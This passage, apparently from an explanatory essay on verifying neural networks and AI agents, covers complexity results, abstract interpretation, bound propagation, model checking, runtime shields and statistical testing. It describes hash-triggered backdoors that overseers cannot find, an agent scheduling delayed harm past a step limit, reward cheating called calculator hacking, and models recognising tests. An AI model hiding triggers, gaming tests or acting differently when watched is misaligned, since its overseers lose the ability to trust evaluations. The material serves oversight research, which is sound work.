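- For each colour, a term rises to 1 if that colour's input equals the label of one of its points, and is 0 unless the input is close to such a label.
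- For each pair of colours, a term rises to 1 only if the two inputs add up to the sum for an actual line.

With three colours there are three terms of each kind, so the output can reach 6 if the puzzle has a solution and never exceeds 5 otherwise. A verification algorithm whose exponent did not grow with the number of inputs would therefore solve the puzzle with an exponent that did not grow with the number of colours, which researchers have long believed to be impossible.

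Froese and colleagues show that estimating a network's maximum output to within a constant factor is just as hard as computing it exactly. They also argue, this time assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, so going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method.

### What the refutation of ETH changed

Trying every assignment of the n variables in a 3-SAT formula takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions an algorithm from 1985 that needs only about 1.618^n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would limit such improvements. It is the conjecture that there is a constant c > 0 such that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas.

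ETH is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation on 26 October 2026, and both proofs have passed the proof checker Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c can work. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another a month later.

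The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, was also refuted. It held that the running time needed to solve satisfiability problems approaches that of exhaustive search as the clauses get longer. *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard* (Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2025) had used SETH to argue that no algorithm, even one that can read all of a network's weights, can integrate the network's output with the rapidly improving accuracy that standard methods achieve on smooth functions. The argument builds on the difficulty of checking whether a network outputs zero everywhere.

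The refutation affects these results differently, depending on what each one assumed:

| Result | Unproved assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bad input to a ReLU network is NP-complete | None (P ≠ NP is needed to conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists) | Stands |
| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | None (to conclude that the exponent must grow with d, one must assume the same for the graph puzzle) | Stands |
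| The exponent must grow in proportion to d, so enumeration is essentially optimal | ETH | Has lost its support |
| Integrating a network's output admits no higher-order algorithm | SETH | Has lost its support |

The reductions are all still correct, so a fast way to verify networks would still give a fast way to solve the graph puzzle. But we have lost the reason for thinking that the puzzle needs as much time as ETH implied. Fortnow points out that a bound can lose its support and still be true. Enumeration may still be the best method for networks with few inputs, and someone may yet prove that from another assumption.

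The new algorithms do not help anyone verify a network today. OpenAI's paper does not state how large an input must be before its best algorithm improves on exhaustive search. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For Anthropic's algorithm, Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* a company estimate that it overtakes exhaustive search only beyond 10^10,000 variables, and no computer could store a formula that large.

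Even a practical algorithm of this type might not be very useful, because translating a network into 3-SAT adds variables for the intermediate results. The controller that reads five 32-bit numbers has 160 bits of input. If it has 1,000 hidden units with 32-bit outputs, those alone add 32,000 variables. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(0.01n) steps would then take about 2^322 steps, while trying every input takes 2^160. Fortnow gives this same reason for why the refutation brings nothing new for other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

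### What hardness means for one network

NP-hardness describes how an algorithm's worst-case running time grows with network size over an infinite family of networks. It does not establish that any particular network is hard to verify. For example, setting all the weights of a huge network to zero makes its output constant and verification trivial, without changing its architecture. Sälzer and Lange observe that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness. An ordinary architecture therefore does not guarantee easy verification, but a given trained network may still be an easy case.

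The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network depends heavily on how many units can switch on or off within the range of inputs that the specification covers. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, and units that never switch within the range don't count toward that number because they behave linearly. If an overseer can establish that all but 20 of a network's 10,000 units stay on or stay off throughout the range, at most 2^20 patterns remain, about a million, and the overseer can check each with a linear program. A narrow range, such as small changes to a single image, tends to leave fewer units that can switch than a wide one.

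Developers can also choose networks that are easier to analyse. Input-convex networks, for example, are designed so that the output is a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues find that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute how sharply the output of these networks can respond to a change in the input, for at least one common way of measuring the change. The same problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

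A developer can also make verification hard on purpose. ReLU units can implement any logical circuit, including a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but designed to be very hard to reverse. A network could perform the forbidden action only when the hash of its input equals a stored value, and behave well otherwise. Someone who knows the right input could trigger the action at will, but an overseer without it would have to reverse the hash to find it, even if they could read every weight. There is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a trigger, but an overseer who receives a network from an untrusted developer cannot assume that it has none.

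## Proving properties by over-approximation

An overseer can prove that a network never produces a bad output without working out exactly which outputs it can produce. The overseer instead computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If this set contains no bad output, the network cannot produce one. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that output. An overseer who accepts an occasional "unknown" can therefore avoid the exponential search whenever rough bounds are enough for a proof.

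### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory of this method, abstract interpretation, in 1977. One of their first examples is the rule of signs. A negative number times a positive number is always negative, so −1515 × 17 must be negative, and there is no need to calculate the product. The rule can't determine the sign of −1515 + 17, because a negative number plus a positive one can have either sign.

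The theory works with two domains. The concrete domain consists of sets of actual values, such as {−3, −1}. The abstract domain is a smaller stock of descriptions, such as "negative", "positive" and "any number". Each description a stands for a concrete set, written γ(a). For every operation f in the program, the analysis needs an abstract version f# that works on descriptions. This version is sound if, for every description a,

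f(x) ∈ γ(f#(a)) for every x in γ(a).

In other words, the new description must cover every result that f can give on the values the old one covers, and it may cover other values too. If each operation's abstract version is sound, any sequence of them is also sound, so the designer of an analysis can check the operations one at a time instead of reasoning about the whole program.

The earlier proof about the doubling program is an abstract interpretation that uses the descriptions "even", "odd" and "any integer". Doubling turns "any integer" into "even", so the total is still "even" after one pass through the loop, and the analysis is finished. But if a counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 on each pass, an analysis using intervals gets [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and never finishes. The Cousots solved this with widening, which jumps to a larger description, such as "0 or more", that further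 passes don't change.

An analysis raises a false alarm when its final description includes a bad value that the program never produces. By Rice's theorem, no sound analysis can clear every safe program, but engineers can often refine an analysis until it clears the programs they care about. In 2003, the analyser Astrée proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight control software were free of run-time errors such as division by zero. It raised no false alarms, partly because its developers had added abstract domains designed for that kind of software.

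### A small network

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 2 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The specification is y ≤ 1.5. Since y equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, its true range is [0, 1], and the specification holds with a margin of 0.5.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity:

1. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2].
2. x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
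3. y therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The analysis raises an alarm because 2 is greater than 1.5, but the alarm is false. For y to be 2, x would have to be 2 in one unit and at most 1 in the other, which is impossible because both units receive the same x. The analysis misses this because intervals record only the range of each unit.

One remedy is to split the input range and analyse each piece separately:

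| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| [1, 1.5] | [1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| [1.5, 2] | [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |

The pieces cover every input, and y cannot exceed 1.5 on any of them, so the property holds. But proving a tighter bound takes more pieces. On a piece of width w between 1 and 2, the upper bound is 1 + w. Proving y ≤ 1.01 therefore takes 100 pieces between 1 and 2, and no finite number of pieces proves y ≤ 1. With ten inputs, cutting the range of each into 100 pieces would give 10^20 boxes.

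Tracking how the two units are related takes much less computation. ReLU never returns less than its input, so ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1. Since x is not negative, ReLU(x) = x. Therefore y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, without any splitting.

Another way to get a tight bound is to change the network to 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which computes the same function on the same inputs. Here 1 − x lies in [−1, 1], its ReLU lies in [0, 1], and interval arithmetic gives y the exact range [0, 1]. A method can therefore succeed on one network and fail on another that behaves identically, because the weights encode the behaviour differently.

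### Linear bound propagation

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) apply the same kind of reasoning to whole networks. A ReLU unit is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole input range, in which case the unit is simply linear. If its input z can go from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit is unstable, and the method encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

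To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier writes the output as a linear function of the units in the last hidden layer. It replaces each unit with one of its two lines, using the upper line if the unit adds to the output and the lower line if it subtracts. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to compute, because each input can be set to one end of its range.

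In the small network, the unit computing ReLU(x) is stable. The other unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output lies between α(x − 1) and x/2. This gives y ≤ x − α(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α. With α = 0 the bound is 2, no better than interval arithmetic, while α = 1 gives the exact maximum of 1. Because the bound depends on the slope, a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

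Some tools use zonotopes instead. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* describes them as a good compromise between efficiency and expressive power.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to verify language models. A zonotope, as the paper defines it, gives every unit a formula in a common set of variables that each range from −1 to 1, so units that share a variable move together. The verifier passes zonotopes through linear layers exactly and encloses each nonlinear function in a linear approximation plus an error interval. For the small network, the standard zonotope enclosure gives y the range [0, 1.5], which is just tight enough to prove the property.

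All of these methods represent the network only approximately. With α = 1, linear bound propagation retains only the bounds x/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 for the small network. These describe a triangle that contains the network's graph and many other points, such as x = 0, y = 1. Many other functions also fit inside the triangle, and the proof that y ≤ 1.5 applies to all of them. The verifier must process every weight, so larger networks take longer, but the time for a pass grows polynomially with the size of the network, not with the number of its on/off patterns.

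### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can divide the problem and try again. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, describe how this works for ReLU networks:

1. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two subproblems, one in which the unit is on and one in which it is off. The unit is linear in both, so the bounds usually get tighter.
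3. Repeat for each subproblem until the bounds prove the property in all of them or a search finds a real counterexample in one.

Once the verifier has split every unstable unit, each remaining subproblem is a linear program that it can solve exactly. The method is therefore complete as well as sound, given enough time. However, the number of subproblems can double with every split, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

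The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). The order in which a verifier splits the problem also affects its speed. Davis (2026) reports that looking ahead at the effects of a split before choosing it consistently speeds up α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Marabou.

Running times vary widely, and nobody knows in advance which problems will be hard. In experiments by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 918 of 929 problems on one benchmark in 1.5 GPU-hours, but only 193 of 500 on another in 52 GPU-hours. Using a statistical model to monitor each run and stop those likely to time out cut the total running time by 64% on average, with about the same number of problems solved.

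### What current verifiers can prove

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on equally priced hardware with a time limit for each problem. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

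These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller is stable within a stated region | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten requirements on the network's turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
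| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. This result does not contradict that proof, because the formulas have at most 100 variables.

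A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem and only 62% of the transformer problems. This is partly because transformers multiply internal values by one another, and straight lines enclose products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes problems that a basic method could easily prove, which lowers the score.

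They had also removed problems for which an attack found a counterexample, which makes false proofs hard to detect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result deserves some caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Another benchmark is deliberately harder to verify. Its generator, Relusplitter, turns stable units into unstable ones without changing what the network computes.

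Most of the effort goes into proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982.

Frontier models are far larger than anything in the competition. Their developers rarely publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

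*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check that small changes to the model's internal representation of a text do not change the predicted next token. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 let some false certificates through. A factor of 2 let none through in 450 tests, which is good evidence for the method but not a proof of soundness. At one size of change, the factor of 2 also lowered the share of cases certified from 54% to 40%.

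The properties are also narrow. Most concern only inputs close to one chosen input, so a proof about one photograph doesn't apply to another. A benchmark called safeNLP is closer to people's concerns about chatbots, such as whether a system recognises that a user is asking if it is human. It represents each sentence as 30 numbers and draws a box around a sentence and its automatically generated paraphrases. The task is to determine whether a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases and found misclassified points in 662 of the boxes. Even a successful proof doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, or paraphrases that fall outside the box.

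Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, including one from α,β-CROWN. Some of these answers were badly recorded counterexamples rather than false proofs. Many verifiers also ignore the rounding in real networks. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

### Theoretical limits of the bounds

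Some false alarms come from the form of the bounds, and more computing power does not remove them. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for every network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They had earlier proved that, for every continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and has almost exact interval bounds. The two theorems are compatible because the unprovable specification may hold only by a tiny margin. Neither theorem establishes that ordinary training will find a network that is easy to analyse.

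Linear bounds have a similar limit when they enclose each unit separately. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of two inputs, so its output never exceeds 1 if both inputs lie between 0 and 1. But the tightest upper line for the ReLU unit is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which allows an output of 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

In 2019, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds obtainable by enclosing each unit separately in image classifiers. These bounds were only slightly better than those of existing fast methods, and a wide gap remained between the robustness they could prove and the attacks they could find. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

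Later methods enclose several units together, which can capture relations between units that are lost when each is enclosed separately. Mao, Zhang and Vechev have since proved that these methods are still incomplete if they make a single pass over the whole input range, but that dividing the inputs into suitable regions restores completeness. This helps to explain why the best verifiers combine bounds with branching.

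### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network so that the bounds work well on it. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each example, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds. Surprisingly, loose interval bounds often produce better results than tighter linear ones. Jovanović and colleagues traced this partly to tighter bounds being harder to optimise, because they can jump when the weights change slightly.

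Certified training lowers accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, networks trained only for accuracy commonly classify more than 95% correctly. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks produced by a recent certified training method. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the unmodified test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%, meaning that the label was correct and no allowed change could alter it. With changes of up to 8/255, which are still hard for a person to notice, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be certified.

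Part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy comes from the verifier's limits. A wider network trained for changes of 2/255 had a higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but a lower certified accuracy (60.3%) than the narrower one. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of test images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all those images were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two.

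## Checking up to a bound and proving by induction

The bounds in the previous section cover a single pass through a network. A controller or an agent acts repeatedly, and each step starts from the state the last one left, so an overseer needs a claim about every step of every run. The overseer can check the first k steps completely, or prove something about a single step that carries over to all later ones.

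### Bounded model checking

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced the first approach in 1999, mainly for computer hardware. A state is everything the system has stored at one moment, written as a string of bits. Three formulas describe the system. I(s) is true if s is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) is true if the system can go from s to s′ in one step, and Bad(s) is true if s is a forbidden state. The overseer then "unrolls" the system by writing one copy of T for each step:

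I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ Bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula is true when s₀ is a starting state, each state leads to the next by the system's rules, and at least one state is bad. The overseer gives the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy it. Any values it finds describe a run that reaches a bad state. If the solver proves that no such values exist, no run reaches a bad state within k steps.

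This is much stronger than running the system for k steps, because the formula covers every possible input sequence at once. A system that reads a 32-bit number at each step has 2^3,200 such sequences over 100 steps, and a solver can often show, without listing them, that none leads to a violation.

*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003), a survey by the same group, works through an example with two processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. The state has one bit for each process, which is 1 while that process uses the resource. Both bits start at 0, and the correct design only moves between 00 and 01 or between 00 and 10. The survey then adds a faulty step from 10 to 11. With k = 1 the formula has no solution, but with k = 2 the solver finds the run 00, 10, 11.

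Solvers of that time rarely got beyond about 80 steps on typical hardware. One exception was a 144-step check on the memory system of Compaq's Alpha processor, which took three hours, compared with twelve for an older method.

A bounded check misses any violation that occurs after the bound. Suppose a program's counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step, and the program performs a forbidden action when the counter reaches 1,000. A check to 100 steps correctly finds no violation, yet the program is unsafe. A check to 1,000 steps would catch the violation, but if the number were 10^18 instead, the code would be only slightly longer and nobody could unroll it far enough.

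### When a bounded check is a full proof

Every finite system has a completeness threshold, a depth at which a clean bounded check proves that no bad state will ever occur. For a safety property of this kind, the threshold is the number of steps within which the system can get to any reachable state. The correct version of the two processes can reach all three of its states within one step, so the check with k = 1 proves it safe for ever. The faulty version needs two steps to reach 11, so an overseer can't assume that the threshold for one version of a system applies to the next.

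The threshold is usually too large to be useful. An n-bit counter needs only about n components but has 2^n states, so a 64-bit counter that goes up by 1 has a threshold of about 1.8 × 10^19 steps.

The threshold is also hard to calculate. The overseer has to show that for every path of a certain length there is a shorter path to the same state, and in 1999 Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient procedure for statements of this form. A solver can more easily check an upper limit on the threshold, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. But this limit can be far above the threshold. If every state leads directly to every other, one step is enough to reach them all, while the longest path without repeats visits every state. The threshold can still be low for real hardware, and the 2003 survey mentions an analysis of circuit structure that found thresholds as low as 20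 for many designs.

### Induction and k-induction

Induction doesn't depend on the threshold. The overseer looks for an invariant φ that no bad state satisfies. Checking a proposed φ involves at most one step at a time, so a solver can do it with a short formula, and the result covers runs of any length.

The hard part is finding φ, because the safety property itself often can't serve as φ. Take a four-bit counter that starts at 0, rises by 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 5. The specification is that it never reaches 10. "The counter is not 10" can't serve as φ, because 9 satisfies it and leads to 10. The counter never reaches 9, but a solver checking one step in isolation can't use that fact. The stronger condition "the counter is at most 5" works. It holds at 0, a counter below 5 rises to at most 5, a counter at 5 returns to 0, and 10 is greater than 5.

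An overseer who doesn't think of the stronger condition can use k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k steps in a row and proves that it holds at the next. The base case is a bounded check of the first k states. In the example, the proof fails with k = 4 because the good states 6, 7, 8 and 9 lead in sequence to the bad state 10. It succeeds with k = 5 because no state leads to 6, so no sequence of five good states can end in 9. If unreachable good states form a loop with an exit to a bad state, no value of k is enough. Biere and colleagues credit Sheeran and colleagues with the remedy of considering only sequences without repeated states. This makes the method complete for finite systems, but k may have to be as large as the longest path without repeats.

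A failed induction can also be informative. For the program that misbehaves at 1,000, a one-step check of "the counter is not 1,000" returns 999 as a state from which the next step violates that condition. The overseer still has to find out whether the program can reach 999, but a check of the first 100 steps would have passed without identifying this state.

For physical systems, which move continuously, the counterpart of an invariant is a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions: B is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and falling wherever it equals 0. B therefore can never become positive during a run, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

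For example, let x be the displacement of a device that returns to rest according to dx/dt = −x. It starts with x between −1 and 1, and displacements of 2 or more in either direction are unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 2 is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 on unsafe states. Its rate of change is 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is −4 where B is 0, so B can't rise from negative to positive. We can therefore prove that the device is safe at all times without solving the equation of motion.

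### Letting a network find the argument

Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one, so researchers have begun training neural networks to find them. If a sound solver checks the proposed invariant over all states, a badly trained network may fail to produce a proof but can't produce a false one.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), applied this to liveness properties of hardware, such as "the buffer becomes full again and again". A neural network assigns each state a number that must fall at every step until the buffer is full. The number can't fall forever, so the buffer must eventually fill. The method runs the circuit on random inputs, trains a tiny network on the recorded steps, and rounds its weights to integers. A solver then searches all possible steps for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the method adds that step to the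 training data and tries again.

With five hours per task, the method solved 180 of 194 tasks, compared with 156 for a leading commercial tool and 117 and 57 for the academic tools nuXmv and ABC. It failed on all ten tasks for one design, a display controller, because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all ten.

Their later paper, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), extends the method to safety. The invariant is the set of states whose number is at or below a learned threshold. Across 634 tasks, the gains were mainly on liveness. On tasks that needed both an invariant and a falling number, the method was faster than leading tools 61% of the time and at least 100 times faster 43% of the time. On pure safety tasks, it only matched the best existing tools, most of which were already fast. So for hardware, there is still only weak evidence that networks find better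 safety invariants than conventional methods do.

Language models can make proposals too. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), GPT-4o mini suggests simplified versions of hardware code, and the solver Z3 checks that each one over-approximates the original.

Neural barrier certificates serve the same purpose for physical systems. Most tools alternate between training a network and checking it with a solver. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead build zonotope bounds into the training objective, so that an error of zero is itself a proof. They tested 13 systems with two to nine variables, training from ten random starting points for each, and all 130 runs succeeded. The established tool FOSSIL succeeded in every run on ten of the systems and in 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. PRoTECT and SynNBC, which are limited to polynomial equations, solved six and five systems respectively. The perfect score deserves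 some caution, because in a follow-up test on three of the systems, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the network and settings.

Nine variables is still few. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables in 13 minutes, using only 13,666 queries to a simulator. Their method works for monotone systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The unsafe states must also be ones where something, such as traffic density, is too high. Then if the highest corner of a box of states leads to a safe state, so does every other state in the box, and one query is enough to check the whole box. For a traffic model with 1,000 variables, they combined a barrier certificate with k-induction, using k = 50,000.

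A few queries are enough here because the overseer already knows the system's form, as with the one-parameter system whose threshold a single query could test. The assumption that the system is monotone has to come from physics or the design, because the queries don't establish it. If that assumption is wrong, the certificate may be wrong too. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but a proof about the larger system may fail even when the original is safe.

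### Changing the system so that a short check is enough

All these methods need a transition formula, equations of motion or a simulator. Nobody has an accurate one for an AI agent that browses the web, because its next state depends on websites and other people. An overseer can instead restrict the agent so that a claim about a few steps is enough.

The simplest restriction is a step limit. If the operator stops the counter program after 100 steps and resets it between runs, checking 100 steps covers everything it will ever do. The forced halting that Melo and colleagues propose appeals for this reason. But a step limit doesn't prevent effects that outlast the run. An agent can use its last permitted step to schedule a harmful task for next month, and the bounded check won't detect this unless the overseer's description of the system includes the scheduler.

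Another restriction is a shield, which checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. An action that does no immediate harm can still be unsafe, because it can make later harm unavoidable. Suppose a robot is 11 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 10 metres per second, and needs 10 metres to stop. Continuing for another second causes no collision, but leaves the robot 1 metre from the wall and unable to stop in time. The shield should enforce the invariant that the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, so it would reject the extra second and brake. Braking reduces both distances by the same amount, so it preserves the invariant from any state that satisfies it. The shield can therefore keep the robot safe indefinitely by checking one action at a time, however the robot chooses its actions.

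AI agents act mostly by calling software tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes intercepting each call and checking it against formal rules. In one example, an agent that updates a calendar event must email every attendee immediately afterwards. A shield that records the update can block all other actions until the emails are sent. But a shield that can only block actions can't make the agent send the emails, so if the agent stops, the attendees aren't told about the update.

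A shield also needs memory to catch actions that are harmless one by one but harmful together, such as reading a confidential file and then opening a network connection. *Tether* (2026) runs each proposed action in a disposable, isolated environment, observes what it does, and attaches labels that stay with the data from step to step. Its rules are written in the proof language Lean, so an overseer can prove that they enforce an invariant such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". Limiting an agent's total spending also takes memory, because a limit of $100 per payment still lets the agent spend $1 million in 10,000 payments.

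These solutions work when somebody has identified what the shield should track. The robot's designers can calculate a stopping distance, but no comparable formula gives the point at which a plausible change to a large program makes a later security breach unavoidable. A shield that checks only a few steps ahead can approve every action leading to that point. Dantas and colleagues find that current runtime monitors for language-model agents give guarantees for only one step or a short horizon.

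*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that stricter rules catch more of these cases but also block more harmless work. It suggests human approval for irreversible actions. This is slower and more expensive, and it helps with delayed harm only if the person can recognise the harm in advance.

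## Probabilistic guarantees and rare failures

An overseer who has no formula for a system's steps can still run the system many times and count the failures. The number of runs needed depends on how low a failure rate the overseer wants to establish, regardless of the system's size. The conclusion holds only with some level of confidence.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and an overseer picks n inputs at random and tests it on each. All n tests succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If the overseer sees no failures, it can rule out every value of p that would have made such a clean result unlikely. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which rules out any p that gives a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

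(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a thousand inputs, the overseer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. To show a rate of at most once in a billion, it needs about 3 billion, which would take 95 years at one test per second. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many tests, while showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

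Widely used systems need very low failure rates. A model that answers a billion requests a day could pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still fail a million times a day. If developers submitted 20 systems that each failed at a rate of exactly 3/n, about one would pass all n tests by luck, so 95% confidence does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

### From tests to deployment

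The derivation multiplies the same probability n times, which is valid only if the tests are independent and the system doesn't change. Three thousand paraphrases of one question are closer to one test than to 3,000 independent tests. When the model is updated or the agent gets a new tool, the count of tests restarts at zero.

The overseer must also draw test inputs from the same distribution that the system will face in deployment. Attackers break this assumption because they search for inputs that cause failures. A failure rate of one in a billion offers little protection against an attacker who can work out which inputs fail.

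Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests realistic by reusing real traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off conversations between users and an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Before the release of GPT-5.4, they set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour, which is what the rule of three gives for 100,000 replies with no misbehaviour.

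Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction. But overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. A confidence limit doesn't account for such differences, because it covers only random sampling error.

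### Systems that can tell a test from real use

If a system can always tell when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, passing any number of tests puts no upper bound on its failure rate in deployment. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and current language models have a good deal of it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. Each model's result is the chance that it gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. These figures measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted, and a model could also answer dishonestly.

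*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found similar evidence using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals. The probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that measured awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to US levels within a few months.

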